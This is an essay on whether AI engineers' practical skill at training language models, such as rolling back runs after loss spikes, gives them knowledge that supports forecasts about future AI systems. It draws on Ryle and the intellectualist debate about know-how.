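# Knowing How and Knowing That in Machine Learning: Does Skill at Training AI Systems Yield Knowledge of Future Ones?

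## The question, and what a training run involves

Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something, such as play the piano, from knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy. The people who train the largest AI models plainly know how to do something difficult. They take a design, a huge body of text and a great many processors, and produce a system that works. Journalists, investors and governments therefore ask them where AI is going, and tend to treat their answers as expert testimony. That is reasonable if skill at training models includes knowledge of general truths about how such systems behave, because those truths would support predictions, but less so if the skill only guides action in conditions like those in which they acquired it.

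Google's training of the language model PaLM in 2022 shows that engineers can know how to fix a problem in training without knowing why it happens. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, mostly fell smoothly during training, but occasionally it shot up. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports that these spikes recurred throughout training, and that Google's engineers responded by going back to a saved copy of the model from roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipping the 200 to 500 batches of data that surrounded it. When they resumed training, the spike did not return.

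The skipped batches caused no spike when the engineers later fed them through the model. They did harm only in combination with the particular state the model had been in, so bad data alone did not explain the failure. The engineers knew how to rescue the run, but they did not know what was wrong with that state.

### Inside a training run

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A training run is one complete process of fitting the model's parameters to data. To compute the loss, the training program looks up the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token that really came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

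$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, had a loss of about 0.88 near the end of its first phase of training, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the right tokens was about 41 percent. Perplexity, $e^{L}$, expresses the same measurement on another scale. Here it is about 2.4, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens.

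Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program draws a batch of text, works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on that batch, and changes the parameters accordingly:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $u_t$ for the update, which an algorithm called the optimizer derives from the current and recent batches. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move. A low rate wastes computing time, but if the rate is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss can rise uncontrollably. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. The K2-Horizon engineers saved one about every 250 steps.

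The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that the engineer chooses and the model does not learn. The K2-Horizon flagship has 375 billion parameters, and its engineers trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.00014 and batches of about 34 million tokens. Testing several settings at that size would have cost too much, so they experimented on small models and extrapolated. The best learning rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needs about half the rate.

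Choosing the batch size took more judgment. The team had planned on 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had used for a similar amount of data. In scaled-down tests on three small models, halving the batch lowered the final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. On text held back from training, the loss fell by only 1.1 and 0.4 percent for two of the models and rose by 0.1 percent for the third. Despite these mixed results, the team halved the batch, a sensible decision that nobody could have deduced from the numbers.

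All this describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large general body of text. Developers then train the model further, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the optimizer changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what this later stage adds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, in OpenAI's own figures. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the move to models that reason at length. Someone skilled at pretraining may have no special intuition for the stage that produced most of that progress.

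### A remedy that works and a cause in dispute

Engineers still rescue training runs by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team did so 40 times on its flagship, not counting routine restarts from the latest checkpoint. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which means the model gave the right token a probability of about one in 65 million. A monitoring program restarted the run from step 199,500, and the spike came back. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there. The run passed that spot only after a return to step 196,000. Near step 200,520, it restarted more than forty times from one checkpoint before a deeper return got it past the problem. The team could have programmed a limit on such repetition, but *K2-Horizon* explains that it chose to let the failures pile up as a signal to an engineer, "who then decides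 how far to roll back," a decision no written rule covers.

Researchers have proposed several causes of loss spikes. Molybog and colleagues, who worked at Meta, blame Adam, the standard optimizer, which scales each parameter's update by a running average of its past squared gradients (a gradient is the slope of the loss). On their account, successive gradients can become correlated, and Adam then makes large updates almost unrelated to the direction in which the loss falls. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, find that the same running average shrinks before a spike, which makes the steps too large for the shape of the loss at that point.

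In one dimension, at the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the lowest point by $1-\eta\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the steps are too long, and each overshoots by more than the one before. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) compares a spike to a ball thrown out of a stiff valley. The threshold is less reliable in real training. Farid found training runs in which several curvatures sat 5 to 14 percent above it without the run diverging. Bai and colleagues matched a version of the criterion to all seven spikes in a small model, but still found precise prediction difficult because random batches add so much noise.

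In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues traced slow, irreversible failures late in training to a different mechanism, rounding error in the model's final layer. Doing that layer's arithmetic at higher precision kept the runs stable. They also tested the PaLM remedy against fast spikes, but skipping the offending batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and ran at deliberately high learning rates, so the result may not carry over to PaLM. If it does, Google's engineers removed each spike but left the model susceptible to more, which would be consistent with their having to use the remedy repeatedly.

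Sometimes engineers do find the cause. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes in the loss to abnormal passages of text, such as a single token repeated throughout. It also reports that the loss dipped sixteen times in each phase of training because duplicate texts had landed at the same place in each of sixteen slices of the data. The engineers left the duplicates in because removing them would have taken too much work. This is the reverse of the PaLM case, where engineers had a convenient fix but no explanation.

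### Know-how, know-that and regime

A person shows know-how, in the sense used here, by doing something well and on purpose. *Knowledge How*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the need for purpose with an example from Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who argued in 1949 that know-how is distinct from knowledge of facts. A clumsy person who trips and a clown who tumbles may make the same movements, but only the clown exercises know-how. This condition matters in machine learning because a training run can recover without an engineer's help. In Meta's own run with 546 billion parameters, most spikes in the loss went away on their own within about a dozen steps. An engineer who had changed a setting during one of those spikes would have seen the run recover, but would have deserved no credit for it.

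Know-that, or propositional knowledge, is knowledge that something is the case. Google's engineers had some of it. They knew that going back to an earlier point in the run and skipping some data got them past a spike, and they had also found that the skipped batches did not cause spikes on their own. But they did not know enough to predict when the next spike would come or whether a larger model would be affected more.

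That last matter depends on the regime, meaning the range of methods, scales, data and hardware within which people have tried a practice and corrected it. When Meta trained models of four sizes, those with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed no explosive spikes, the one with 65 billion showed moderate instability, and the one with 546 billion spiked prominently. Someone who had only worked on models of up to 30 billion parameters would have had no occasion to learn about the problem. But the limits of a regime can move. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reports that two instabilities known from large models also appear in small ones at high learning rates, where the same remedies work, and describes two cases in which researchers could predict an instability before it emerged. A forecast is in-regime if it concerns systems within the regime, and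 out-of-regime otherwise.

The question about builders' authority is really three questions. Does skill at training models include knowledge of truths, or is it only a readiness to do the right thing at the right moment? If it includes truths, are they general, or specific, like "on this cluster, going back 100 steps is usually enough"? And do the general ones hold outside the conditions in which the builder learned them? Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. For example, the inverse-square-root rule for learning rates is a truth, and a fairly general one, since the K2-Horizon settings follow it from 0.9 billion parameters to 375 billion, but that does not establish whether it would hold for a different architecture or optimizer.

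### Access, theory and skill

Builders may forecast better than outsiders for reasons other than skill, such as having seen results that outsiders have not. Until November 2026, outsiders had no series of pretraining losses for OpenAI's models. Then the company published figures for 13 of them, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release as rare transparency from a closed laboratory. Cotra and Denain (2026) work at METR, which evaluates AI models but does not build them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they used the figures to fit a line and reported that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. OpenAI's staff could have fitted that line earlier, but this would have been evidence only of their access to the data.

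Second-hand access can also change a forecast substantially, and using it doesn't require having trained a model. In November 2026 METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50 percent chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely to happen in 2027.

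Builders may also have the advantage of knowing a theory, either an explanation or a quantitative law, published or private, from which predictions follow. Anyone who reads the theory can use it, including people who have never managed a training run. If builders keep it private, their advantage is again a secret rather than a skill.

The remaining advantage is skill itself, such as judging how far to roll back a run or which of two ambiguous small experiments to trust. Only this advantage is in question here, and much of the evidence about "insiders" does not isolate it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed its forecast, along with trend extrapolation and expert feedback. That experience might consist of seeing unreleased results, hearing ideas in meetings, or completing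 training runs successfully. If a forecaster with that background turns out to be right, we can't tell from the success alone which of these helped.

### The next run, the next generation and the long run

Forecasts also differ in how far ahead they look. The shortest-range ones concern the loss the next run will reach and whether it will stay stable. Some of this is predictable. Four K2-Horizon models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, trained on the same texts, had nearly the same loss curve once the team divided each curve by its final value. The division only forces the curves to match at the end, so their agreement elsewhere is informative. Spikes in the same project were harder to predict. On the flagship model, the most obvious warning sign, the size of the gradient, was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, and the team suspects that the rise was already part of the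 spike.

Forecasting the next generation of models requires predicting what they will be able to do, and a predicted loss is not enough for that. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and said to expect further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, replied that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Long-run forecasts also cover systems that people may build by methods not yet invented.

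Long-reach forecasts are often out-of-regime and short-reach forecasts in-regime, but not always. A forecast about next month's run is out-of-regime if the run uses an untried optimizer, and a forecast for five years ahead could be in-regime if methods and scales hardly changed.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also proposed common limits on how far developers may lower loss until they can better understand and monitor AI, as *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) relates. How much weight a builder's word deserves thus became a policy question, because governments and rival companies considering such limits must decide whether to trust the forecast more because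 its author helps build the systems, or only as far as the published figures support it.

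## Ryle's case that skill is not knowledge of truths

If skill consists of knowing truths, then anyone who can train a large model knows some truths about training. Ryle argued in the lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) and the book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that skill consists of something else. Philosophers now call the view that know-how is a kind of know-that "intellectualism", and usually name Ryle as its chief opponent. His own target was a slightly different doctrine, that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule and then applies it.

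### The well-informed bad player

Ryle imagines a good chess player who tells a poor one every rule, tactical maxim and trick he can think of. The poor player memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. An intellectualist might object that he has memorized the maxims without really knowing them. Ryle replies that a poor player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it. Even if it comes to mind by luck, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to apply it. This is the insufficiency argument, that knowing truths, however many, is not enough to make someone skilled.

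*Knowledge How* gives a more recent version of the argument. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this but would still drown. Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, considers answering that "could" means "could after training", and that know-how requires knowing a truth about what the learner can do in their present physical state. But a skilled swimmer who had lost her memory might learn that truth by watching a recording of herself from the day before, and she would drown too. Some intellectualists therefore add that a skilled person must think of the method in an action-ready way, under what they call a practical mode of presentation. They thereby concede to Ryle that hearing and believing a truth is not enough for skill.

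Ryle also adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion, but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this further truth and still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher can go on adding truths of this sort forever without getting the pupil to draw the conclusion. Ryle infers that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some truths to others, which is different from knowing one more truth.

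Stanley answers that the pupil does not really understand the word "if", because anyone who understands it is disposed to draw the conclusion. This answer relies on a disputed theory of meaning. It also makes being ready to do something part of understanding a truth, which brings the intellectualist closer to Ryle.

### The regress

Ryle's most famous argument is that the doctrine he opposes would make intelligent action impossible. If every intelligent act had to get its intelligence from an earlier one, nobody could begin, just as nobody could borrow money if nobody had any. *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument in more than one way. The contemplation version has four premises:

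1. Anyone who performs an action uses know-how in performing it.
2. Know-how is knowledge of some proposition (something that is either true or false).
3. To use knowledge of a proposition, a person must contemplate that proposition.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself an action.

If an engineer rolls back a training run, the premises imply that the engineer uses knowledge of some proposition, perhaps that rolling back gets a run past a spike, and must contemplate it. But contemplating it is an action, so it also requires know-how. That know-how is knowledge of another proposition, which the engineer must also contemplate, and so on without end. Engineers do roll back runs, so at least one premise is false. Opponents of intellectualism reject the second premise.

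Carl Ginet argued in 1975 that the third premise is false. When Ginet leaves a room, he uses his knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, but automatically, without putting the thought into words. The first premise also needs a restriction, because someone who trips by accident uses no know-how. If it covers only intentional actions, it may not cover contemplation, since a driver who brakes at a red light need not intend to think about the light. Alva Noë has suggested that such thinking could be intentional but unconscious, though it is hard to see why it always would be. The contemplation version therefore fails against intellectualists who accept that people often act on what they know without stopping to think about it.

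The employment version drops contemplation:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses know-how in performing it.
2. Know-how is knowledge of some proposition.
3. Using knowledge of a proposition takes know-how for using it, and this know-how is distinct from the knowledge itself.

The engineer no longer has to contemplate anything, but needs know-how to use the knowledge about rollbacks. If that know-how is knowledge of a further proposition, using it takes further know-how, and the regress returns. Intellectualists reply that people can use what they know without first deciding to, in a way that is more like a reflex than an action. Stanley adds that the argument would also apply to Ryle's own view, because if using knowledge of a fact always takes further know-how, using know-how should too.

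Weatherson (2016), in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress*, defends Ryle on this point by treating skills as dispositions. If a string is disposed to sound middle C when struck, no intermediate step is needed between the blow and the note. An intellectualist can answer that knowledge is a disposition too, and Weatherson grants that in theory it could stop a regress in the same way. He doubts that it does so in practice, because people usually face too many considerations to go through them all, and picking out the right ones takes skill.

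### Knowing what to think about

Weatherson revives the regress argument by asking whether an act is intelligent, which need not depend on whether it is intentional. Stanley holds that bringing knowledge to mind is automatic, so it can go well or badly but cannot be intelligent or stupid. Weatherson objects that forgetting a friend's birthday is automatic yet stupid.

He gives an example that involves a forecast. Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, and parties that Jack attends usually go badly. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and predicts a success. It was smart of her to think about where Jack was, and it would have been stupid to consider an alien invasion. If thinking of the right consideration takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of a proposition, then Suzy must also apply that proposition intelligently,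 and the regress starts again.

Intellectualists can reply that an intelligent act may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This stops the regress, but it doesn't explain why Suzy thought of Jack and not of aliens. In *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, Small (2017) makes the same objection using Ginet's example of opening a door. Someone may know that they could open it by kicking it, turning the knob, or asking a subordinate, but this knowledge doesn't explain why they sensibly choose the knob, or why they turn it without tearing it off. Small argues that if automatic mechanisms do the choosing and the fine control, intellectualists avoid the regress only by giving up on explaining what makes the action intelligent. *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) likewise argues that Stanley's way of stopping the regress cannot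 adequately explain skillful action.

Weatherson also describes someone who has the relevant knowledge but lacks the skill of calling on it. Bob is working on a puzzle about functions of rational numbers. He knows that restating such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers often helps, and would say so at once if anybody asked. But nobody asks, the idea never occurs to him, and he fails to solve the puzzle.

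In the opposite case, two economics students, Ross and Rachel, must predict how an earthquake will affect several connected markets. Both quickly choose a suitable model. Rachel knows that its assumption of perfectly rational buyers and sellers is false, but has sensible reasons for using it anyway. Ross thinks the assumption is literally true and that the model would be useless if it weren't. Weatherson concludes that Ross chose skillfully without knowing that the model was relevant, because his belief that it was is closer to a lucky guess.

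Weatherson admits that the example can be challenged, for instance by saying that Ross does know the model is relevant despite his bad reasons. The case of Bob is harder to dispute because such lapses are common. Weatherson takes it to refute only the claim that intellectual skill is the same thing as knowledge of truths. He accepts that learning many facts often produces a skill, and is sympathetic to the idea that when people say someone "knows how", they often mean a practical kind of propositional knowledge.

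### Skill, habit and learning

Ryle thought that know-how is a disposition, a readiness to act in certain ways when the occasion arises. Some dispositions are simple, such as the brittleness of glass, which means that it will shatter if hit hard enough. A skill, however, shows itself in indefinitely many ways. To decide whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or by skill, Ryle would look at how he shoots when the wind strengthens or the target moves, his past record, and the advice he gives to the man beside him.

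A habit is also an acquired disposition, but each habitual performance repeats the last. People form habits through drill, as recruits do when they learn to shoulder their rifles by numbers. Training in a skill adds criticism and example to drill, which teach learners to judge and correct themselves. Ryle's mountaineer, crossing icy rocks in the dark in a high wind, watches his step, makes tests, repeats whatever works, and is still learning as he goes. The monitoring program that kept restarting the K2-Horizon run from the same checkpoint worked more like a habit, while the engineer needed something like the mountaineer's judgment to decide to go further back.

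Ryle thinks this kind of practice comes before its theory. People reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down rules for it, and caught fish before Izaak Walton wrote his manual of angling. Such authors draw their principles from what skilled people already do, and the principles are useful mainly to learners. Some skills have no written principles. A witty person can make good jokes and recognize bad ones without being able to give a recipe for either.

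Ryle's gradability argument rests on the difference between training and telling. A pupil acquires a skill by degrees, whereas a teacher can impart a truth in a moment. We also say that someone partly knows how to do a thing, but not that someone partly knows a fact. *Knowledge How* sets out Carlotta Pavese's reply. A person can know in part who came to a party, or know it better than someone else does, although this is plainly knowledge of facts. Knowing how to do something could likewise mean knowing more or less of an answer to the question of how to do it, which defeats the argument from the way we talk. To explain slow learning, Pavese holds that the answer must include a practical representation of the task, which takes time and practice to master. This preserves intellectualism while accepting Ryle's observation that a novice needs practice as well as information.

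### What Ryle was trying to explain

Scholars disagree about whether Ryle's main claim was that know-how is not propositional. Small thinks Ryle was asking what makes an action intelligent. Most people would call a theory anti-intellectualist if it held that know-how is a non-propositional state of mind that causes the right movements. On Small's reading, Ryle would reject that theory too, because he denied that actions get their intelligence from a separate inner cause. He thought that someone who acts intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, not thinking first and moving afterwards.

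Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, reaches a similar reading through history. He finds the position Ryle attacked, which Stanley had said nobody held, in the work of the philosophers G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing. He also shows that "intellectualism" and "anti-intellectualism" already named two sides in a long dispute about human motivation in philosophy, psychology, economics and political science. Kremer argues that Ryle was looking for a third position because he thought both sides had too narrow an idea of how reason enters into action.

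In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Julia Tanney adds that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense. In ordinary speech the two phrases are often interchangeable. Saying her puppy knows how to sit on command means the same as saying he knows that he should sit on command, so Tanney doubts that the phrases name two kinds of knowledge.

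One objection to these readings is that Ryle said in 1945 that he wanted to prove that "knowledge-how cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that". Small answers that by "knowledge-how" Ryle meant whatever explains the intelligence of an action. That fits most of the text, but it still means Ryle denied that knowledge of truths alone could explain that intelligence.

None of this implies that skilled people lack knowledge of truths. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, find no evidence that Ryle would deny that someone opening a door knows that turning the knob will open it. They point out that, in his view, all but the simplest skills require some intellectual capacity, including the ability to understand instructions.

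### What follows for forecasting

Ryle did not write about forecasting technology, so we have to infer what his view implies for AI builders. He came closest when he considered the idea that know-how is knowledge of generalizations about what results certain actions tend to have in certain situations. A forecaster would want to know such generalizations. Ryle answered that a person could accept any number of them and still be unable to cook, and that a good cook might never have considered one. He added that drawing sound generalizations from experience is itself something people do well or badly.

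If that is right, forecasting is a practice with its own training and correction. An engineer who rolls back a training run soon finds out whether that fixed the problem, but someone who predicts what models will be able to do in five years may have to wait five years to find out whether the prediction was right. An engineer could therefore have a long career of successful training runs with very little practice at long-range forecasting, and skill at training models would not automatically carry over to forecasting.

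Ryle similarly argues that a person may know how to behave without being able to give good advice about it, because advising also takes the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. When builders testify about the future of AI, listeners can easily judge how well they express themselves, but can learn little from this about how well they have abstracted from their experience.

Skill includes some ability to predict. Ryle held that people use their knowledge of how to tie a clove hitch both when they tie one and when they see someone else make a mistake and foresee the result. By the same reasoning, an engineer who sees a colleague set the learning rate far too high, and predicts that the loss will blow up, is using skill at training models. But Ryle describes learning as preparation for varied demands "within certain ranges". A good marksman can allow for a change of wind, but this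 doesn't imply that he can foresee the next generation of rifles. On this view, an engineer's skill gives some support to in-regime forecasts and much less to out-of-regime ones. Ryle says that people who use concepts well but cannot state the rules for using them are like people who know their way around their own parish but could not draw a map of it, let alone of the region beyond.

But builders may also know general truths, and their skill may have helped them find some. Ryle thought that discovering any truth takes know-how, and that a scientist is primarily someone who knows how to settle certain kinds of question. An engineer who is good at designing small experiments may well discover a law that holds for large models. Listeners should then trust the forecast because of the experiments that support the law. The engineer's success with large runs is weaker support, because the engineer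 could be like Ross, who picked the right model for the earthquake but was wrong about why it worked. Such an engineer would do well while the familiar methods lasted, but would be wrong about when they would stop working.

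## The intellectualist reply, and what kind of truth a skilled engineer knows

Following Ryle, philosophers long believed that know-how is an ability or a set of dispositions, not knowledge of any truth. Cath (2019) writes in *Knowing How* that this view faced no serious challenge until 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that know-how is a kind of know-that. If they are right, an engineer who can rescue a failing training run knows at least one truth about how to do it. Whether knowing this truth helps the engineer forecast anything depends on what it is about.

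### From "knows where" to "knows how"

Stanley and Williamson started from ordinary sentences such as "Hannah knows where to find a nickel" and "Hannah knows whom to call for help in a fire." Each contains an embedded question, which is a question inside a longer sentence. On the standard linguistic account, such a sentence is true if Hannah knows an answer to the question. She knows where to find a nickel if she knows, for example, that she can find one in a jar in the kitchen, and this is knowledge of a fact.

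"Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" looks like another sentence of this type, so Stanley and Williamson treated it in the same way. An answer to the question "How to ride a bicycle?" picks out a way of riding. Hannah therefore knows how to ride if, for some way of riding, she knows that it is a way for her to ride. Writing $K_S$ for "S knows that", the general rule is:

$$S \text{ knows how to } F \iff \exists w\; K_S(w \text{ is a way for } S \text{ to } F)$$

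The symbol $\exists w$ means "there is at least one way $w$", so someone with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make it.

The words "for S" matter because "knows how" is ambiguous. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, points out that a ski-jumping instructor can know how people do a jump without knowing how to do it herself. Similarly, a journalist may know how engineers rescue training runs, but he knows how to rescue one himself only if he knows of a way he could do it.

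Löwenstein (2011), in *Knowledge-How, Linguistic Intellectualism, and Ryle's Return*, argues that even if linguists can tell us exactly when a sentence about know-how is true, it doesn't follow that they have told us what know-how is. He compares such sentences to "Tom knows what it is like to be a bat," which, on the same linguistic account, is true if Tom knows a fact about what being a bat feels like. But Löwenstein thinks that knowing what an experience is like essentially involves acquaintance with the experience, which is not the same as knowing a fact about it.

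Löwenstein also discusses Ian Rumfitt's objection that Stanley and Williamson relied too heavily on English. To say that someone can swim, a French speaker says "il sait nager", literally "he knows to swim", with no question word. Stanley replied that such sentences contain an unspoken "how". Russian makes this reply harder to defend because it has a separate verb for know-how, *umet'*, which never takes a question or a "that" clause. Russian speakers can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano in the sense of the ordinary verb for knowing, but not in the sense of *umet'*.

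According to a possible intellectualist reply in *Knowledge How*, the first half of the Russian sentence may mean that John knows how people play the piano, and the second half that he does not know how to play it himself. English speakers draw the same distinction with one verb. The reply explains why the sentence is consistent, but it doesn't show that *umet'* refers to knowledge of a fact. To show that, intellectualists must translate *umet'* as "knows how" and then apply their own analysis of the English phrase, an analysis their opponents reject.

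Intellectualists have another argument that doesn't depend on linguistic evidence. Someone who defuses a bomb by cutting a wire at random has not defused it intentionally, probably because they didn't know that cutting that wire would work. If acting intentionally requires both know-how and knowledge of the means, a simple explanation is that know-how is at least partly knowledge of the means. Kieran Setiya has questioned whether intentional action requires even belief. A patient who has recovered from paralysis but doesn't believe it can still try to clench a fist and succeed. Some intellectualists reply that high enough confidence can amount to knowledge. But engineers often try a remedy that they think will probably fail, so this reply would not cover every case in which the remedy works.

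### Practical modes of presentation

The case of the beginner who watches a swimmer showed that the rule for "knows how" is too easy to satisfy. Stanley and Williamson therefore added that a person must know the relevant truth under a practical mode of presentation. They modeled this on a distinction that many philosophers already accepted. Suppose John sees a man in a mirror and thinks, "That man's pants are on fire", without realizing that he is the man. When he realizes it, he thinks of the same fact in a new way, and acts. Similarly, Hannah might watch a cyclist and know that *that* is a way for her to ride, without yet thinking of it as a cyclist does.

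Noë objected that this comparison assumes what Stanley and Williamson needed to prove. Everyone agrees that John's two thoughts concern one fact, but an anti-intellectualist denies that knowing how to ride is knowledge of the fact Hannah learned by watching. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, replies on Stanley and Williamson's behalf that the argument from grammar gives them an independent reason to say that it is. Anyone who rejects the argument from grammar can therefore also reject this argument for practical modes.

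Glick's own objection is that the practical way of thinking may be a result of know-how and not part of it. A pianist who plays a difficult passage can think of her finger movements as "these movements" in a way that her audience cannot, but only because she already knows how to play the passage. Glick also finds it hard to say what makes such a thought practical. It cannot be the feeling of moving one's body, because people know how to solve puzzles without moving, and some people have learned to act without any sense of their own movements.

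Carlotta Pavese tries to make the idea more precise by comparing practical modes to computer programs. A program breaks a complex task into operations the machine can already carry out and specifies how to combine them. On her view, a person thinks of a task practically if they represent it as a set of instructions, each of which they can follow. An experienced engineer can follow the instruction "Choose a healthy checkpoint", but a novice who reads it in a manual can't.

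This is much clearer, but it makes know-how depend on abilities, which is what Ryle's followers wanted. Glick describes John Koethe's similar worry that intellectualists can explain practical modes only by bringing in something anti-intellectualist. Stanley would not see this as a defeat. In *Know How* (2011), he says he thinks intellectualism seems surprising only because people wrongly assume that knowing a fact is purely contemplative and has no direct role in action.

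If Pavese is right, practical knowledge is closely fitted to the person who has it and to the equipment they use. A program made up of one machine's basic operations may be useless on another, and its user can't tell from the program which other machines could run it. An engineer could therefore have complete practical knowledge of how to rescue training runs on one cluster without knowing whether the same steps would work on another.

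Ryle's contrast between training and telling raises a related problem, that people cannot pass on practical knowledge just by stating it. Intellectualists answer that the same is true of some knowledge of facts. A witness who saw a murder knows something that a juror cannot fully learn from the testimony. The witness can still tell the jury who did it, and an engineer can still state a forecast based on experience nobody else shares, though listeners cannot examine all the grounds for it.

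### The lucky light bulb

Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that a true, well-justified belief can fail to be knowledge because it is true only by chance. If know-how is knowledge of a fact, the same kind of luck should rule it out too. Yuri Cath devised a case in which it seems not to. Charlie wants to change a light bulb, so he looks up the instructions in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*, which are correct and which he understands perfectly. But the book's disgruntled author filled the rest of it with misleading instructions, so Charlie was very lucky to read an accurate page. Cath's intuition is that Charlie knows how to change a bulb, although he does not *know that* the method in the book is a way to do it.

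Stanley replies that people also tolerate luck in uses of "know" that plainly concern facts. Suppose a teacher hands each child a note naming a city, and only one note says "Vienna". We might well say that the child who gets it knows what the capital of Austria is, though that child is right by luck. J. Adam Carter and Duncan Pritchard think that know-how does differ from knowledge of facts in this respect, but only for some kinds of luck. Their experiment with Joshua Shepherd on people's intuitions had mixed results. The case of lucky know-how therefore gives some reason to doubt intellectualism but doesn't refute it.

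The example also bears on forecasts. An engineer might learn how to rescue training runs from a laboratory manual that is right about the rescue procedure but wrong about nearly everything else. He may do the job as well as anyone, and perhaps we should say that he knows how. But if he also got his views about larger models from that manual, they are probably false, and his success with the procedure is no reason to trust them.

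### Skill as a disposition to know

In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) extend their theory from know-how to skill. They define being skilled at something as being disposed to form knowledge appropriate for guiding one's actions when doing it, so on their account a skill is not itself a stock of known truths. A skilled tennis player is disposed to know where to move her racket as each serve comes, and what she knows differs from serve to serve.

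This definition answers an objection by Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that experts cannot be applying stored facts because they respond well to situations they have never met. Stanley and Williamson agree that stored facts would not be enough. A good conversationalist knows at one moment that she should speak now, and at another that she should stop. She does not know that one should always speak or never speak, since neither is true. A basketball player with a good feint knows that *this* defender is likely to fall for it *now*. It would be hard to describe all such moments in general terms, and a player who had learned the formula would still have to apply it in a fraction of a second. An archer likewise needs to know about this bow, this arrow, this wind and that target.

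Stanley and Williamson allow that skill can include some lasting general knowledge, as skill at chess may include remembering a number of openings. But they hold that general knowledge alone can hardly make anyone skilled. The K2-Horizon run fits this account well. After repeated failures, engineers had to decide how far back to go. An engineer needed to know that *this* run should restart from *that* checkpoint, and no written rule supplied that knowledge.

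Stanley and Williamson also distinguish skill from power. They say that two weightlifters with the same technique are equally skilled even if one can lift 100 pounds and the other 150, because each knows just as much about how to grip the bar and when to use full force. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that trains a better model only because it has more processors has not shown more skill. So even if skill at training supports forecasts, the laboratory with the best model may not have the best forecasters.

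Riley (2017), in *What skill is not*, objects that people can decide whether to use their skills. A person's character may firmly set her against using a skill, and against forming the knowledge that goes with it, without making her unskilled. For example, an engineer might resign on principle and refuse to look at a loss curve ever again. She would no longer be disposed to know when a run needs rescuing, but she would still be good at rescuing runs.

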